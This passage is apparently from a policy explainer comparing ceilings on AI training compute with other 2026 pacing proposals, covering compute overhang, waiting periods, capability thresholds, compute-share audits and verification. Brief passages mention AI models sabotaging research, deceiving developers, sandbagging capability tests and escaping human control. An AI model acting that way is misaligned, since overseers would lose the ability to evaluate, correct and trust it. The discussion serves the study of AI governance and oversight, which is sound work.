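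In other ways, a compute ceiling is sturdier than the debt limit. A developer that reaches the ceiling can still sell inference, so governments don't face a deadline like a default date that forces them to act. Raising the ceiling under MIRI's rule would also require two rival governments to agree, while raising the debt limit requires only Congress and the president. Lawmakers have also bargained over the debt limit, and the laws that lifted it in 2011 and 2023 capped some spending. Parties to a compute ceiling could similarly agree to raise it in return for more inspections.

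### Why the battleship limit lasted longer

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each fleet and stopped most new construction for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington limits expired two years later.

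Naval competition shifted to cruisers, as nuclear competition later shifted to warheads under the missile ceilings. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies built many close to the maximum size, and some secretly exceeded it. The London treaty then limited the cruiser fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan. Under a compute ceiling, developers would have similar reasons to compete through post-training, inference and automated research, and the parties might need a second agreement to cover these.

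The naval treaty also took away ships that a country could have used to break it. According to MIRI's draft, the treaty named the ships each country had to scrap, dozens in all, and the parties exchanged inventories and promised to notify one another when they replaced a ship. A country that left the treaty had to build new ships, and Japan's battleship *Yamato* took from November 1937 to December 1941 to build. A ceiling above today's largest training runs would not require developers to scrap anything, and one with enough chips could finish a forbidden run about 100 days after deciding to start.

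| | Debt limit | Naval treaty | Compute ceiling above the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to raise it | Congress and the president | Five governments | At least two rival governments |
| If nobody agrees | Default | No extra battleships | No larger runs |
| Existing stock | Debt remains | Navies scrap ships | Chips remain |
| Time needed to exceed it | Days | Years | Months |

The ceiling would be hard to raise, like the naval treaty's limit on battleships, and somebody could exceed it quickly, as with the debt limit. Governments may also lack one reason they had to keep the battleship limit. The treaty saved every government that signed it the cost of building more battleships, whereas larger training runs may earn money for companies.

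### Compute overhang

If a ceiling collapsed, companies could combine the chips they had bought for inference and experiments into runs far larger than any before. Suppose that when training runs first reach the ceiling, the largest cluster needs 100 days to complete one. If the largest cluster then becomes 2.5 times as powerful each year, a 100-day run could use about 16 times the ceiling after three years and almost 100 times after five.

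Developers could do larger training runs by moving chips from other work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this could let them keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total stock of chips grew more slowly. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, reallocation would multiply training compute by a further two to four over that time. But owners who build only for inference may install slower links between chips, which would make the largest runs harder.

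If the ceiling collapses, several competitors might go straight to training models with 16 times the compute it allowed. Without a ceiling, training runs would probably have reached that size too, but developers would have passed through the sizes in between. They could have found problems in a model trained with twice the old limit before training one with 16 times.

A prominent objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A rests on the same worry. The plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. It is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster. From about 2030, it would pause AI software progress but let chips accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry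 wood. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) attributes the objection to the researcher Tom Davidson.

Davidson's figures come from the plan's own assumptions, under which the world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold, and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as without the delay. In 2040, after four, it would be 5^4, or about 600, times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the delay would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

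Algorithms are a problem as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so anyone who broke the deal could use all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to act first.

How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Davidson accepts that a faster explosion adds little risk if the slower one was already 99% likely to kill everyone. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make things much worse.

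Another weakness of a ceiling on training runs is that it leaves automated AI research legal, so a larger stock of chips could speed up that research even if everyone complied. Plan A forbids an intelligence explosion, so under it the extra chips become dangerous mainly if somebody breaks the deal.

### How fast could research go?

More chips can't shorten every step of research. If an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait a week for the result, however many others they run at the same time. To fit a year of progress into 14 hours, they would have to remove nearly all such delays at once, with no time to check whether their shortcuts worked.

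The table applies the AI Futures Project's estimate to a stock of chips that grows 2.5-fold a year under a ceiling. The last column assumes that 5% of the original research time is waiting that can't be shortened, and even that small amount makes a large difference.

| Years under the ceiling | Growth in chips | Speed-up by the estimate | Speed-up with 5% fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5x | 1.9x | 1.8x |
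| 3 | 16x | 7x | 5x |
| 5 | 98x | 25x | 11x |
| 10 | 9,500x | 600x | 19x |

If 5% of research time can't be shortened, a year of research would take at least 18 days. The 600x estimate is therefore much less reliable than the 25x estimate, which may itself be too high. But even if a year of progress took one month, governments would have little time to notice and respond, so the objection doesn't depend on the highest estimate.

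### Limiting or destroying the chips

A cap on the world's stock of chips would deal with the overhang directly. Davidson leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres at first, then improving AI slowly through software. The parties could allow more chips later if this went badly, whereas if they expanded chip production first and changed their minds, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that many people depended on.

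He also sees drawbacks to capping chips. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, but they may have to give that up to get the same ability from fewer chips. Covert projects could steal new software more easily than new hardware. A low cap on legal chips would also make hidden chips more valuable, because a secret cluster would be larger relative to everyone else's. And a cap would stop construction at once, so governments would lose the political advantage of a ceiling that restricts no one at first.

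MIRI considered a stricter agreement that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose instead to keep the chips under inspection so that people could go on using existing AI. Its draft does require inspectors to certify that broken or surplus chips have been destroyed. Until they do, the chips count as working. Otherwise a government could report chips as scrapped and hide them.

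Plan A lets the stock of compute grow and relies on destroying the new compute if the deal fails. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project concedes that a collapse could leave racing countries with 10 to 100 times as much compute as before. He wants them to destroy the data centres built after the deal, returning everyone roughly to where they started. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new compute. In Davidson's account, almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running.

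Davidson doubts this would work. The parties would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, before the violator could finish its models or copy them elsewhere. They would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

A government might also harm itself by carrying out the threat. In Plan A's projection for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country also stores some older chips that the other can't destroy. The United States has 80% of these stored chips and China has 8%. If the United States broke the deal and China responded as agreed, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, which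 would make the threat more credible but also remove the last chance to correct a false alarm.

A country able to destroy a rival's chips could use that power for purposes other than enforcing the limit. The forum critique *AI 2040* points out that if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by crippling both economies. Governments might therefore reject a training limit that required them to accept this threat.

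A milder remedy may be enough for a training ceiling. The parties could require every data centre built after the agreement to have the slow links between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest. If the agreement collapsed, the owners would have to rewire the sites before starting a very large run. Rewiring might take months rather than years, but this remedy wouldn't require anyone to destroy a working data centre. It would not prevent an intelligence explosion driven by inference.

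### Four designs compared

The table follows four designs that start at 10^28 FLOP on the day the ceiling binds. It assumes that each year clusters become 2.5 times as powerful and training methods become three times as efficient.

| Design | Ceiling after three years (FLOP) | Largest feasible run ÷ ceiling | Growth in effective compute at the ceiling | If the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
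| Fixed number | 10^28 | 16 | 27x | It stays |
| Halves every year | 1.25 × 10^27 | 125 | 3.4x | It keeps falling |
| Doubles every year if developers prove safety | 8 × 10^28 | 2 | 216x | It stays |
| Halves every year unless the parties agree to hold it | 1.25 × 10^27 to 10^28 | 16 to 125 | 3.4x to 27x | It falls |

A fixed ceiling is the simplest to verify, but it allows more capable models every year and still builds up an overhang. A ceiling that falls on a schedule limits capability much better, but after three years it makes the overhang eight times as large as a fixed ceiling would. It therefore has a greater need for a cap on chips or some other remedy.

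A ceiling that rises with proven safety would leave a smaller overhang and give companies a reason to invest in safety research, but it is difficult to decide what counts as proof. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The paper acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors. Its proposal would also let the United States relax the maximum if China sped up. This would keep the rule from binding only one side, but it could let both sides loosen it in turn.

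Plan A has a moving limit of this kind, but on capability instead of compute, and the two countries raise it together. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that they can't just leave the limit where it is, because long agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had disrupted it, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He wants the parties to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. But *AI 2040* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to monitor compute and threaten to destroy it, yet has no procedures for making decisions. If the countries disagreed about when to raise the limit, the lack of procedures would matter as much as the limit itself.

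A ceiling that fell by default would change who benefits from a deadlock. Under MIRI's rule, a government that wants more capable models can block every reduction and still get them as training methods improve. If the ceiling halved each year unless both governments voted to hold it, that government would have to persuade the other to agree or offer something in return. The debt limit shows the risk of making inaction too painful, since Congress has never accepted the consequences of doing nothing. Two governments facing a steep cut each year might agree to cancel it every time, so a small annual cut would be more likely to survive.

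Any of these designs also needs a withdrawal rule. A government that can withdraw overnight has little reason to accept a tighter ceiling or negotiate over a higher one. The naval treaty required two years' notice, and its limits applied to Japan until the end of 1936. A compute agreement could require the same notice and keep inspectors in the data centres during that period. A government determined to race could expel them, but its rivals would then know at once that it meant to break the ceiling.

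## Why do the pacing proposals of 2026 mostly choose other limits?

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI systems without stopping it. The main pacing proposals of late 2026 limit what models can do, or how companies use them to build the next ones. The main concern behind these proposals is that AI systems will speed up AI research, which a ceiling on training runs doesn't restrict. Several also call for limits that take effect soon. A high ceiling is still easier to check than most of these limits and could be combined with them.

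Some evidence supports the worry about automated research. According to the Spanish-language site Diario TI, METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check the finding. OpenAI has rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement.

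### Amodei's capability thresholds

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

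According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggested in September that governments could either limit the compute companies use for capabilities research or block models that pass a capability threshold without safety and security measures to match. He now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer as well as for slowing down.

Amodei was comparing thresholds with a limit on research compute, but his reason also applies to a ceiling on single runs. Suppose the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP and two developers each plan a run of 2 × 10^27. One has protected its model against theft and tested it thoroughly, and the other has done neither. The ceiling stops both runs, and it would allow both if they were small enough, so the careful developer gains nothing from its extra work.

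Under Amodei's plan, an agency such as CAISSI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would set the thresholds. The agency could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. He also points out that a compute cap, unlike capability thresholds, would directly reduce demand for chips, which may make thresholds easier for investors to accept.

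Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can tell when they would first stop a model. An agency that wants to block a training run before it starts has to predict what the model will be able to do, and training compute is one of the few things it can measure at that point.

The tests could also be weak. The blogger thezvi supports audits and risk reports but doubts that they would constrain companies much, because a company could write a report that satisfies the law without serving its purpose. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy. He also thinks evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

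### How much time does a waiting period buy?

Amodei's speed limit applies to using new models in research. Diario TI reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement, while still letting people use AI as an assistant.

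Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). It has also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start, and that the company decides what counts as safety work during the 14 days.

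Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could improve to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of about four months for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays are short because researchers would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

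In these results the total delay is two to three times as long as a single wait. If the ratio for the 60-day wait held, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. By this estimate, his own 60 to 90 days would not achieve that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. In one calculation he assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if each one held up all research.

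In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a stricter rule of the same kind: companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If the 60-day ratio of delay to waiting time held for nine months, the delay would be about a year and a half. The true delay could be shorter, because the ratio was already lower for the longer of the two waits.

The nine-month rule would slow progress most when models were improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model would be much weaker than the newest one. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only slightly. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their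 own research, which would give everyone else more time to react.

A high ceiling would do none of this. Developers could use each new model for research as soon as they had trained it, as long as the training run stayed within the limit.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argue that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

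Companies would write the limits into shared safety standards. Before a model passed each capability threshold, its developer would have to show that the safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people could still monitor what the model is doing, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The limits could rise as safety methods became more reliable and people's own abilities grew, changes that a limit stated in FLOP can't reflect.

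As a basis for the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average prediction error per token)

A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Larger training runs and better pre-training methods both lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would cover some of the algorithmic progress that a FLOP ceiling misses.

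OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. OpenAI's published perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's value might have allowed almost three years of progress. Pachocki also concedes that values are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

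OpenAI does not give a value for the limit or say who would enforce it. It says shared standards would let companies develop stronger models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. When it paused training of its most capable models earlier in the autumn, it did not know whether its competitors were applying similar standards. A voluntary standard would leave much of that problem in place, because a company could still gain by ignoring the standard.

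### Dividing up a company's compute

The AI Futures Project would also let the government decide how companies divide their compute. At least 70% would go to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. As a stopgap, the government could require companies to use 100% for customers, which would pause frontier training while companies kept earning money.

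Under the publication rule, nobody has to decide which research counts as safety work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the compute and then give the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rule seemed to work. Some material, such as code that reveals a model's design, could stay private.

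A 70% minimum would change companies' behaviour immediately. Anthropic's spending figures imply that customers, including free users, used at most 34% of its compute in the first half of 2026, so the company would have to at least double that share. The AI Futures Project is sure that strong pacing makes sense once AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start strong pacing now, but all want to try a moderate version immediately.

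Limiting the share of compute that goes to research wouldn't hold back research forever. In one example by Larsen and Dean, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing, so cutting it to 5% is a 13-fold reduction. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, researchers would have as much compute as before the cut in under three years. The government would have to keep lowering the share to prevent this, just as it would have to lower a ceiling to offset better methods.

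Larsen and Dean describe how to check the shares. A company records every job, including which chips it used, how many hours it took, who started it and which model or data it involved. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says had no effect on capabilities. An outside auditor checks the results. The same records could show whether a company had respected a waiting period.

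Companies could disguise research as customer service. For example, an outside firm could use a developer's model to produce training data and sell the data back to the developer. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Larsen and Dean think that, with further measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the 5% that companies could use for capabilities research.

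### Limiting the risk directly

All of these rules measure something other than danger. The AI Futures Project would ideally rely on its risk limit, applied by outside assessors. Its example assumes that a full-speed transition from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40%. With three leading companies, this works out at roughly 1% per company per month.

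The total risk also depends on how long the transition lasts. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together run a 42% risk over 18 months and a 60% risk over 30. If the rule slowed the transition to 30 months, each company's monthly maximum would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

Under a risk limit, companies would get credit for precautions that don't count under other limits, such as withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developers. But the assessors would have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project admits that compute limits are safer from such pressure because they apply equally to every leading company.

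### Agreements between rivals and limits on chips

The AI Futures Project's rules for companies could begin in the United States alone. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which limits how much time domestic rules can gain. An international agreement could gain years or even decades, but the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on auditors and would need equipment that works even if one of them tries to cheat.

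Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*, starts at that level. Besides the joint limit on capability, it would require all AI research to be public, which would make violations easier to spot and give companies less reason to do secret capabilities work. The parties would also refit data centres so that the chips could run models but not train them. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments had to act without such preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

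The "hardwired pause" goes further back in the supply chain, by halting production of training chips. Chips already sold could still train models.

### The proposals beside a high ceiling

| Limit | What it measures | When it first binds | How rivals could verify it | Does it reach AI-driven research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute ceiling | FLOP per training run | Between 2027 and 2030 for 10^28 to 10^29 | Count chips and account for their hours | No |
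| Capability thresholds | What a model can do, and its safeguards | Unknown, no values proposed | Test each other's models | Yes, if the tests cover research ability |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Time since training | With the next much stronger model | Inspect records of internal use | Yes, by delaying it |
| OpenAI's limit | Perplexity and other tests | Unknown, no value proposed | Run the same test code on every model | Only through the capability limit |
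| Shares of 70% and 25% | How a company uses its compute | Immediately | Check job records, with network taps between countries | Yes, by limiting its compute |
| Nine-month rule | Age of models used in research | Immediately | Inspect records of AI activity | Yes |
| Risk limit | Estimated chance of catastrophe | When estimates exceed the maximum | Agree on assessors with full access | Yes, if assessors include it |
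| Plan A | Capability, on a joint schedule | About 2030 | Network taps, refitted data centres and public research | Yes |
| Hardwired pause | Chips that can train frontier models | Immediately for new chips | Inspect factories and count existing chips | Only by limiting the supply of chips |

Checking the limits that cover AI-driven research requires detailed knowledge of what companies do. A rival government would have to read records of computing jobs, judge whether a task counts as research, or trust a test score. To check a ceiling, inspectors would mainly have to rule out one very large training run.

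For example, if auditors missed 6% of the work at a site as large as Colossus 2, the owner could secretly complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 11 months, but a run of 10^28 FLOP would take almost nine years. Even a company with five such sites would need nearly two years for the larger run. Records too inaccurate to enforce a 5% research share could still be good enough to enforce a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP.

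### Using the ceiling as a backstop

A ceiling could help when the other limits fail. For instance, developers might train a model to do badly on capability tests, a practice called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, such as by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks. If auditors missed it, a ceiling would still restrict the size of the next training run.

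Governments could combine a compute ceiling with Amodei's thresholds by requiring an agency's approval for any run above 10^28 FLOP. This would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, which a flat prohibition doesn't. But the ceiling would no longer be fixed, and rival governments would have to trust each other's agencies or share one.

A ceiling would be more useful if combined with a rule on AI research. With only a nine-month rule, companies could still train much larger models using older assistants. A ceiling alone would let the newest models start improving their successors at once. Together, the two rules would slow both routes, although human researchers would continue to find better methods.

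The ceiling would add little while stricter rules were working. A company with no more compute than Colossus 2 would need over a year to reach 10^27 FLOP if it could use only 5% of its chips for capabilities research. The ceiling would matter if the government raised that share or the company acquired much more compute. The parties would also have to agree on the ceiling separately from the other rules, so that it stayed in force if one of those rules collapsed.
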